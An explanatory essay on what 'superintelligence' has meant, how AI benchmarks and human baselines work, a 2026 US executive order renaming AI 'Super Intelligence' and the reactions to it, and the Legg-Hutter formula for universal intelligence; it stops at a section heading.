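# Superintelligence as a label: what benchmarks can show and who decides what the word means

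## What superintelligence has meant, and how AI systems are tested

Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1960s, mostly as a possible future of artificial intelligence (AI), but have never agreed on a test for it. In September 2026, a US executive order gave the two-word form an official meaning too by telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. Companies and journalists also describe AI systems as "human-level" or "generally intelligent" based on test scores. To judge such a claim, a reader has to know what the speaker means by the label and what a test score can establish.

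### The names

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which asked for two months and ten men for a summer workshop. They conjectured that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Their topics included language, "neuron nets", self-improvement and creativity, and they hoped for a significant advance on at least one of them by the end of the summer. The proposal sets no minimum level of ability, so even a program that plays chess badly belongs to the field.

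Ten years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Irving John Good (1965) described a level of intelligence at which a machine can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces the passage. To meet this standard, a machine must outperform even the cleverest person by a wide margin at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine would also be better than people at designing machines. It could build a machine better than itself, which could then build a better one, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

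The argument uses only one item from that "all", skill at designing machines. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of later versions of the argument, likewise notes that an intelligence explosion requires only the domains that bear on improving intelligence. If Good's reasoning holds, a machine that is brilliant at AI research but hopeless at everything else could start the same process without being ultraintelligent in his sense.

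The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" the definition that most later writers quote, though his wording changed over the years. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. He left open whether it would run on a computer or on cultured brain tissue, and whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but in his view they are not intellects, and they do worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation.

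Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines the word more loosely. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes the book as applying it to an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in "virtually all domains of interest". This version refers to "humans" instead of the best human brains, and "humans" could mean the ablest people or typical ones. Wilks (2019) quotes another version, which he says Bostrom concedes is vague. It again uses "the best current human minds" as the comparison, but requires superiority only in "many very general cognitive domains". A system that beat the leading experts in many broad fields but failed badly in several others would satisfy that version, but probably not the one that requires "virtually all" domains.

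Bostrom's definition excludes existing machines because it requires breadth. *AI as IA* (2025) gives Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an example of what Bostrom called a "domain-specific" superintelligence. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) prefers the word "savant" for any system far above humans in only one or a few domains, including the pocket calculator, and objects that "narrow superintelligence" corrupts the original definition. It also contains a drawing of a hypothetical superintelligence that outperforms a human in 17 of 20 domains. That is one reading of "virtually all" in Bostrom's definition, which gives no number.

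Bostrom also distinguished three forms that a superintelligence could take:

- A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, is far above that of any cognitive system now in existence.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on the book, explains this by analogy with the difference between humans and other animals.

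The collective form relaxes the 1998 exclusion of groups, since a large and well-organised enough group could now qualify in principle. The forms would also produce different test results. A speed superintelligence might score no higher than a good student on an untimed exam, and its advantage would show only if the exam were timed.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a level below superintelligence, usually means an AI system about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks, but writers disagree about which people. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, place AGI at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) calls "human-level AI" a problematic definition because it doesn't specify which humans or which capabilities, and proposes instead a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence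 that matches or exceeds top human capability. Some researchers divide AGI into levels, and AI companies have written their own definitions.

*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) takes the minority view that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, because an AGI could achieve all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence. This follows only if "AGI" means something wider than human ability, as it does in that paper. A system at the median human level would not necessarily be superintelligent, although Genewein and colleagues expect the first such system to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are.

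Genewein and colleagues set a far higher bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI) than Bostrom, who in 1998 compared superintelligence with the best single brain. Their ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of an entire research field, working on a single problem for ten years, and it would need perhaps a tenth of that time or less. The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without that restriction, the standard would keep moving, because people become more capable as their tools improve. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence by first building one.

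| Source | Term | How much better | Than whom | At what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | ultraintelligent machine | "far surpass" | any person, however clever | all intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, 1998 | superintelligence | "much smarter" | the best human brains | practically every field |
| Bostrom, 2014, as quoted by Trazzi and Yampolskiy | superintelligence | "greatly exceeds" | humans | virtually all domains of interest |
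| *Keep the Future Human* | AGI | equal or better | top human capability | a broad range, with autonomy |
| Genewein and colleagues | AGI | roughly equal | the median human | most cognitive tasks |
| Genewein and colleagues | ASI | reliably better, and faster | large groups of experts | virtually all tasks and domains |

### How a test works

Researchers compare AI systems mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Suppose a benchmark has 100 multiple-choice questions on pharmacology, each with four options. A language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) gets 82 right. Forty third-year pharmacy students, working for two hours without books, get 75 right on average. Press releases about real systems often rely on this kind of comparison.

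The same answers can produce different results under different scoring rules. With one point for each right answer, the model scores 82 and the students score 75. Many human exams also subtract a third of a point for each wrong answer, to cancel the benefit of guessing among four options. If the model answered every question, its 18 mistakes lower its score by 6 points, to 76. If the students left blank every question they did not get right, they stay at 75, and the model's lead shrinks from seven points to one.

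The harness is the software around the model during the test. It determines the model's tools and memory, the number of retries and the time limit. A harness with a search engine would let the model look up what the students had to remember. One that allowed five attempts at each question and gave credit if any was right would probably raise the score a good deal without any change to the model. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and a report that names only the model is incomplete.

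Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance. They may reword the instructions, show the model a few solved examples, or allow it more computation before it answers. One tester with a plain prompt gets 82, and another who spends a week on the prompts might get 90. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot do something. If the answers did not leak to the model beforehand, 82 is closer to a floor than to a ceiling on what it can do with these questions. Human scores also depend on effort, so students who receive a bonus for each right answer may outscore students who do not.

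The human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Here it is 75, the average of forty students working without books. Practising pharmacists might average 90, and the best of the forty students might have scored 94, so the headline "above human level" would be fair only if it mentioned the students. Good's definition and Bostrom's 1998 definition both require a comparison with the best people, and the students' average doesn't show how well the best people would score.

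A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems. If next year's models get 96, 97 and 98 on the pharmacology questions, the differences may come from ambiguous wording or a mistake in the answer key. A system slightly better than the best pharmacist and one vastly better would both score near 100, so the results could not show the "far" in "far surpass". Genewein and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report* for the finding that many benchmarks have saturated in recent years.

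The invented result shows only that the model did better than the average of those students on these questions, with this scoring rule and this harness. Even that depends on which questions the test-writers picked. If the 100 questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the usual 95% margin puts the model's success rate on the whole pool between about 74% and 90%, and the lower end is below the students' average. The result doesn't show whether the questions were in the model's training data, or whether the model could do a pharmacist's job, where patients describe their symptoms badly and there are no four options to choose from. It also doesn't measure ability in law, engineering or social skill, and a claim of superintelligence covers nearly all such abilities.

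### Three kinds of definition

Whether any score could settle such a claim depends on the kind of definition behind the label.

A stipulative definition assigns a meaning to a term. Good's definition begins with "Let", and Bostrom's 1998 definition uses the phrase "we mean". The US order likewise defines "Super Intelligence" and "SI", "for purposes of this order", as what federal law already calls artificial intelligence. A stipulation can be useful or confusing, but it cannot be true or false, so no experiment could confirm or refute it. The danger lies in switching between senses of the word, because meeting the order's definition does not show that a system outperforms anyone at anything.

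A descriptive definition reports how people use a word, and the report can be wrong. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ αλλάζει όνομα και στην τεχνολογία*, a Greek news article on the renaming, says that academics have used "superintelligence" since the 1990s for machines that do not yet exist. Bostrom's 1998 paper supports that date. Business Today explains the research term as a stage at which machines surpass humans in every domain. This is too strict to describe Bostrom's usage, because he wrote "practically every" and "virtually all". A good descriptive definition helps a reader work out what a speaker probably means, but it cannot be more precise than the usage it records, and *Don't Fear the Reaper* calls Bostrom's wording "provocative but fuzzy".

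A measurement can settle whether a label applies only if the label has an operational definition, which specifies a test and the score required. For example, a model could be defined as "student-level in pharmacology" if it answers at least 75 of the 100 questions correctly, with one attempt at each and no search engine. If the model scored 82 under those conditions, it qualifies, and anyone who doubts the result can run the test again.

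The Legg-Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use to give their terms some formal grounding, defines intelligence as an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. The definition is mathematically precise, but nobody can administer the test because there are infinitely many tasks. In 2020, *Human ≠ AGI* concluded from Legg's definition that AI was arguably already smarter than any human, because one person can learn only a small fraction of all domains. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg, still describe the models of 2026 as not yet general enough for AGI. Neither paper bases its conclusion on a computed score.

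A definition that names a workable test can still miss what people care about. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages and tries to tell a machine from a person. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Trazzi and Yampolskiy recount that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman later convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. If Turing's figure is the pass mark, a machine has to fool at least 30% of judges, and Goostman passed. But its makers had presented it as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy who spoke English poorly, which gave the judges a reason to forgive its mistakes and ignorance.

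## What the US order renaming AI changed and what it did not

If no test result could rule out a capability label, the label carries no information about the system and no score can support it. It therefore makes sense to check whether a claim that a system is "superintelligent" could fail a test before looking at the test itself. Executive Order 14434, which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026, is a convenient example because it is short, contains its own definition, and applies one of the field's most ambitious words to software of every quality. The official version is the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), and Hindustan Times reprinted the full text.

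### From the UN speech to the signing

On 19 September, Trump asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose a new name for AI from "Superior Intelligence", "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence", according to IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*. He ran more than one poll, and *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reported that "superior intelligence" won at least one of them. Trump settled on a name that was not among the three.

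Trump announced the new name on 22 September in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly. He said the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake and it is not fake". He said all US documents, "and hopefully the world's", would from then on use the "much more accurate" word "super". Walker found it unclear whether Trump meant to refer to the research concept. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) described the name as "an existing term of art".

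The next day Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* spells the term as one word, as researchers do, which leaves two readings. Kratsios was rejecting international control either of machines far more capable than the best humans, which is the research sense, or of every AI system already in use, which is the sense Trump had introduced a day earlier. On the same day, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described a proposal in Congress to ban superintelligence, meaning one type of AI and not the whole field.

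Trump previewed the order on the morning of 29 September while launching America.gov, a government website that answers questions in plain language. "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial," he said (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*). He then had lunch at the White House with nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders to discuss the risks of AI, and signed the order hours later. The White House unveiled the order together with a voluntary accord with the industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

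### The order, clause by clause

Section 1, which states the order's purpose, claims that today's leading systems do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". It also claims that they help Americans achieve what was previously impossible in science, medicine "and nearly every other domain" of human effort. The section names no system, no benchmark and no group of people for comparison. It uses the word "increasingly" twice without giving a starting point or a threshold.

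The order's phrase "nearly every other domain" covers the fields in which people can do more with a machine's help, while Bostrom's similar phrase, "practically every field", covers those in which a machine would be much smarter than the best people. A machine can help people in a field without being better at it than they are. A good reference book, for example, lets a pharmacist do things that would otherwise be impossible, but that doesn't make the book a better pharmacist.

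Section 1 claims that present systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when the term "artificial intelligence" first came into use. This can be roughly checked against the 1955 proposal that McCarthy and colleagues wrote for their summer workshop. The proposal already covered every feature of intelligence, so it would be hard for any system to far exceed what it envisioned, though today's systems are far beyond anything the group could have built at the workshop.

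Under the policy at the end of Section 1, the executive branch will write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", and "will not acknowledge the usage" of the older terms "in any applicable setting". The order doesn't explain what acknowledging a usage involves or which settings are applicable.

Under Section 2, agencies must use the new words in letters, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other "non-statutory documents", as far as the law permits. They do not have to change existing regulations, presidential actions, contracts or grants. An agency can therefore comply and still use both names, for example in a press release about Super Intelligence that announces enforcement of an older regulation on artificial intelligence.

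Section 3(a) defines "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as the technologies and systems that the term "artificial intelligence" covers in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code. Congress wrote that paragraph as part of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. To qualify, a machine-based system must be able to "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", for objectives that people have set. Under the definition, such systems take inputs from machines and people, perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into a model by automated analysis, and use the model to produce options for information or action. The paragraph sets no standard for how well a system must do any of this, so a system that makes bad predictions can still qualify.

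President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, since revoked, used the same paragraph to define artificial intelligence, so two administrations with very different policies gave their orders the same scope.

Section 3(b) gives the president's assistant for science and technology 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to enact, one "that reflects the capabilities described in section 1". This is close to an admission that the definition in section 3(a) does not reflect them. Section 4 contains the usual provisos that agencies must carry out the order consistently with the law and that the order creates no right anyone could enforce in court.

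Sections 1 and 3 of the order are inconsistent. According to section 1, today's systems represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence", which implies that Super Intelligence is something more than AI. But section 3 defines the term to mean AI. Under that definition, section 1 says that the systems represent not merely artificial intelligence but a new era of artificial intelligence.

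### A substitution test

Readers can test a sentence that uses any capability label in the same way, by replacing the label with its definition and asking what evidence would make the new sentence false.

Suppose a federal agency announces that it now uses Super Intelligence to screen benefit claims. Under the definition, this means that the agency screens claims with a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. Evidence that the agency screens claims by hand would refute the announcement, but evidence of mediocre software would not.

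Three systems show how much the definition takes in. The test results here are invented.

| System | What it does | Test result | Official name on 28 September | Official name on 30 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-scoring model | predicts which borrowers will fail to repay | ranks the defaulter as riskier in 78% of pairs | AI | SI |
| Spam filter | decides which emails to hide | catches 970 of 1,000 spam messages | AI | SI |
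| Frontier language model | answers questions and recommends actions | gets 82 of 100 pharmacology questions right | AI | SI |

The credit-scoring model is the least obvious member of the list. A bank sets its objective, to estimate the chance that an applicant will not repay. The applicant's form supplies the human input, and the bank's payment records supply the machine input. An automated procedure fits the model to past loans. The model then scores new applications, and the bank acts on the scores. On a natural reading the model plausibly qualifies, though a lawyer might argue that reading a form is not "perceiving" an environment. A pocket calculator probably doesn't qualify, even though it is better at arithmetic than any human, because it builds no model of anything.

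The government called the systems that meet the statutory definition "AI" on 28 September and "SI" on 30 September. The same systems met the definition on both dates, and their scores did not change. If the economy changed and the credit-scoring model got worse, until it ranked the defaulter as riskier in only 50% of pairs, no better than a coin toss, it would still be called Super Intelligence. The name is not evidence of ability, because it does not depend on any score.

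Lawyers who advise on the order agree on its legal effect. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence" And Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes*, a legal briefing, concludes that the order changes federal terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, also finds existing legal definitions unchanged for now, but expects the new terms to cause difficulties for organisations whose internal rules rely on the old ones.

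### The reasons for the name and the objections to it

The administration gives two reasons for the change. First, it says the old name no longer fits the technology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order, quoted by MeriTalk, says the new name "conveys the true capabilities" of current technologies, while "artificial intelligence" implies mere imitation or automation. Second, the administration says "artificial" sounds fake.

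The complaint about "artificial" is partly justified. The word can describe something real that people made, such as artificial light, or a substitute for the real thing, such as artificial flowers. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, said he preferred "SI" because "artificial" reminded him of sweeteners and flavourings, according to InfoCom's *Ο Τραμπ χαρακτηρίζει «εχθρούς» όσους επιμένουν στον όρο «τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»* (2026), a Greek news report. But replacing "artificial" with "super" also drops the information that people built the system and adds a claim about how good it is. "Machine intelligence" would have removed the suggestion of fakery without adding that claim.

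Reporters also say the White House had a motive that the order doesn't mention. Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve public opinion of AI during a backlash over electricity prices and jobs. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

Critics mostly object that the name is inflated. Simon Coghlan, a lecturer in digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, said it "exaggerates the current capacities of AI". The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?* quotes him and Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, who calls the name "just marketing" and thinks developers have every interest in using it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) objects that the latest models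 are extremely good at particular tasks but nowhere near the superintelligence that experts describe. Some of the experts in Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) call the term more aspirational than accurate.

Whether these critics are right depends on which meaning the audience hears. The order assigns the word a meaning, so its definition doesn't exaggerate anything. But when Trump defends the name as "more accurate", he is using "super" as a description, so it is fair to ask what the systems are superior to, and at what. Neither section 1 nor the fact sheet gives an answer that a tester could use.

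The most likely harm is that people will confuse the two meanings. Someone could reason that the Department of Energy funds research with Super Intelligence, that superintelligence surpasses the best human minds, and that the department therefore has machines that surpass the best human minds. Both premises are true, but they use the term in different senses, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

Spelling does little to prevent the mistake. The research term is usually one word and the government's is two, with capitals, but several news reports on the order print the government's term as one word, and the two terms sound the same in speech. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes Trump saying of existing technology on 4 December that it "might be too super" at times and that people have to be a little careful with it. The same article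 quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warning about a possible future superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

### The definition due in November

The proposal under section 3(b) could turn the name into a capability label. Kratsios, who is also the president's assistant for science and technology, is responsible for the proposal. In it, he must assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the statutory definition of artificial intelligence, list the amendments other statutes would need, and recommend any further action by the executive branch.

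The 60-day deadline passed on 28 November, and it is unclear whether Kratsios met it. The order requires him to submit the text to the president but doesn't require anyone to publish it. On 6 December Giella was still using the existing statutory definition to explain the government's term. Under section 3(a), that definition remains in force until the president or Congress replaces it.

If the proposal keeps the present wording and changes only the name, the label will still cover all three systems in the table and will still not depend on ability. If it limits "Super Intelligence" to systems with the capabilities of section 1, the label presumably no longer covers the credit-scoring model and the spam filter, and somebody has to decide which language models are good enough. That would require a test, because no official can tell just by looking at a model whether it "amplifies human ingenuity"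 enough.

Replacing the old definition with a narrower one would also have side effects. According to the Mondaq briefing, agencies have used the wording of section 9401(3) in contract requirements, reporting duties, grant programmes and guidance. If a contractor must report every AI system it uses, for example, and the new definition covers only the most capable models, the contractor could stop reporting its credit-scoring software even though the software hasn't changed. The briefing also says that the definition might expand to include frontier technologies, and that the package might try to override state laws on AI, which the order doesn't address.

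Congress would have to pass whatever Kratsios proposes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, wrote on 1 December that from the following year Congress would not call artificial intelligence "SI", except for a frontier language model that is close to "the high bar of super intelligence" or has reached it. Lieu uses the president's two-word spelling but, like the researchers, makes the term depend on ability.

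### Who adopted the new words

Federal agencies changed their language, some faster than others. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical standards for AI, posted a notice that it "is working to update its communications". On 9 November the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, held a roundtable on machine-understandable data "in the age of super intelligence" (Newsroom America, *SEC Chairman Atkins Delivers Closing Remarks at Roundtable on Machine-Understandable Data*, 2026). A week later the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted the terms in its public communications. IBTimes UK notes that the FDA also clarified that the order creates no new obligations for anyone who submits information to the agency. A company applying for approval of diagnostic software therefore must supply the same evidence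 as before.

The name also spread to government bodies. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In November the Pentagon renamed its digital and artificial intelligence office after Super Intelligence, according to 72news.ru's *Трамп решил сделать термин «суперинтеллект» обязательным* (2026), a Russian news report based largely on an article in *The Atlantic*. The new name does not by itself show that the office acquired any new models.

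The old term is still used in many places, including the White House. On 8 October Trump declared that the White House considers anyone who says "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026) cites Axios's observation that his own staff were still using the term. The web page with the order's fact sheet has menu links labelled "Lead the World in AI" and "AI.Gov".

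Two months later Giella found both names on the websites of major departments. The State Department calls Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain, its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", but uses "AI" four times further down the page. The Department of Energy announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects on its list have "AI" in their descriptions, including the Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization.

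California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-10-26 on 30 September, the day after Trump's order. It directs state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". A company that reports the same chatbot to both governments may therefore have to use two names for it. As long as the federal definition stays the same, the company will only need to take some care with its paperwork.

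Private companies can choose which term to use. Elon Musk announced that SpaceXAI, the AI unit of his company SpaceX, would become SpaceXSI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, ruled out renaming his company but said it already talked a lot about superintelligence and would continue to. According to InfoCom, which reports both decisions, Meta had named a division Superintelligence Labs before the president's campaign, with the future of AI in mind. The three companies can therefore use nearly the same word for current products, a research goal, or both.

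Six company leaders also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the day of the order: Altman, Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and mainly concerned with measures such as internal and external auditors who assess safety. Signing it is a promise about auditing and is not evidence that the signatory has built a superintelligence or claims to have built one.

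After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on 25 September, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). According to the United States, both sides had agreed to the term. In its own statement, which The Express Tribune covered in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), China called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A researcher searching for agreements on superintelligence could easily mistake the dialogue for a negotiation about machines that surpass humanity.

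### Can the SEC make the term mandatory?

On 28 November Trump criticised Fox News presenter Shannon Bream for repeatedly saying "artificial". He added that SEC chairman Paul Atkins "will soon be making that term mandatory", because Atkins, like him, "likes ACCURACY in language". Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'* reproduces the post. Trump didn't say who would have to use the term, and a day later the SEC had not announced any formal change.

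If he meant the SEC's own staff, there is little to dispute, because the government can require its employees to use standard language in official communications. FIRE, a free speech advocacy group, explains this in *Can Trump force Americans to call AI 'super intelligence'?* and sees a serious constitutional problem only if the SEC tries to impose the word on companies.

The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), a Bloomberg report, sets out how the SEC might try:

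- It could use its statutory power to define terms, and tell companies that a similar term would mislead investors.
- Its staff could issue guidance, look for the old term in company filings, and make companies explain why they used it.
- It could write a binding rule, which would probably require a formal process and an analysis of costs and benefits.

The order's own definition weakens the first route. If "SI" and "AI" cover exactly the same systems, it is difficult to show that investors who read "AI" have misunderstood anything. A binding rule has a related weakness, because companies would pay to rewrite their documents and investors would learn nothing new about the products.

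Either the rule or the guidance could also be challenged in court under the First Amendment, which protects people and companies against compelled speech. The Russian summary of the *Atlantic* article mentions a 2015 appeals court ruling that the SEC cannot force companies to use particular wording. The description fits *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, which concerned a rule requiring companies to state that some of their products had "not been found to be" free of minerals that finance war in the Congo. William Birdthistle, a former head of the SEC division that oversees investment funds, doubts that the agency could enforce the term even with every tool it has.

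To defend a rule, the SEC would have to explain what the new word adds. If it adds nothing, the rule has no benefit to justify its costs. If it conveys that these systems are superior, the government is making companies repeat its opinion of a technology, which is what FIRE objects to. That answer would be particularly awkward for the SEC because it also penalises companies for overstating what their AI can do.

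### Whether a name changes how people judge a system

Renaming a system may change what people believe about it, even if its benchmark scores stay the same. Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this in two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, published as *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*. They described automated decision-making systems with different terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The term affected how complex people thought the systems were, as well as evaluations such as trust. The researchers warned that communicators could exploit this.

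The White House's hope that a new name will alter opinion is therefore reasonable in principle. But the studies predate the name "Super Intelligence", and they don't show how "super" would change opinion. The word might make people expect fewer mistakes and check the system's answers less carefully. It might also frighten them, particularly if they have heard the warnings about superintelligence.

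Researchers could test the effect of the name directly and cheaply by giving 1,000 people the same description of a program that screens benefit claims, with "artificial intelligence" in a random half of the copies and "Super Intelligence" in the other half. They would then ask whether an official should be allowed to follow the program's advice without checking it. Because only the name differs, a large gap in the answers would have to come from the name. With 500 people in each group, a gap of less than about six percentage points could easily be chance.

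The polls around the renaming can't replace such an experiment. Trump's followers on Truth Social chose to take part, so they don't represent the public, and the options they were given on 19 September included neither the old name nor the one he eventually adopted. The Quinnipiac poll asked about guardrails and data centres. In an NBC exit poll in November, five weeks after the order, more than half of the voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Lau and colleagues cite this poll, but its question measured how much the technology mattered to voters, not what they thought of its name.

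## Turning a definition into a test

On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted "AGI has arrived" about GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Huang was making a claim about what the software can do, unlike an agency that writes "Super Intelligence" because an executive order requires it. But he didn't define AGI, so nobody could check his claim.

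To test such a claim, someone has to choose which people to compare the system with, which tasks count, and how to combine many results into one verdict. Researchers have made these choices in very different ways. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is an author of three of the proposals, and even those three differ.

### A formula for every computable task

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition condensed from a range of informal ones. An agent is anything that receives information and acts on it. An environment responds to the agent's actions with observations and a reward, a number indicating how well the agent is doing. In one of the paper's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if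 the guess is right. The player is the agent, the coin-tossing system is the environment, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. These terms can describe almost any exam, game or job.

Their formula adds up an agent's results over all environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its universal intelligence.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of them.
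- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a description of it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Suppose only three environments existed, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that collects the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing in the others scores about 0.001. A generalist that collects half the reward in the two simpler environments and nothing in the third scores about 0.078, or 80 times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rate the chess computer Deep Blue very low, below a crude learning program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

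The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter wanted to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, even setting aside the infinite number of environments. To show that a 500-bit program is the shortest description of an environment, a tester would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and there is no general method for telling whether they will ever stop and print the right description.

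The formula also contains no comparison with people. Legg and Hutter rejected scores like IQ, which rank a person within a group, because some machines might be many orders of magnitude better than others, and because the ranking would shift whenever the technology improved. The top of their scale is the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. But they didn't know where a human would fall on the scale. Because much of the brain specialises in processing information from the senses, they wondered whether some learning algorithms might already score higher than people. Without a human score, the formula can't show whether a machine greatly exceeds the best humans.

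*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights. The objection matters because the weights largely determine which system scores highest. Treating a patient or negotiating a treaty presumably takes a long program to describe, so skill at either would barely affect the total score. The weights also depend on the language the programs are written in. Legg and Hutter reply that switching languages changes any complexity by at most a fixed amount, which is small for reasonable choices of language. Even so, a change of 10 bits multiplies or divides a weight by about 1,000.

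They answer the practical complaint by distinguishing a definition from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence has none. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Similarly, if intelligence were defined as passing a fixed list of tests, a developer could build a system just to pass those tests.

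### Learning speed instead of skill

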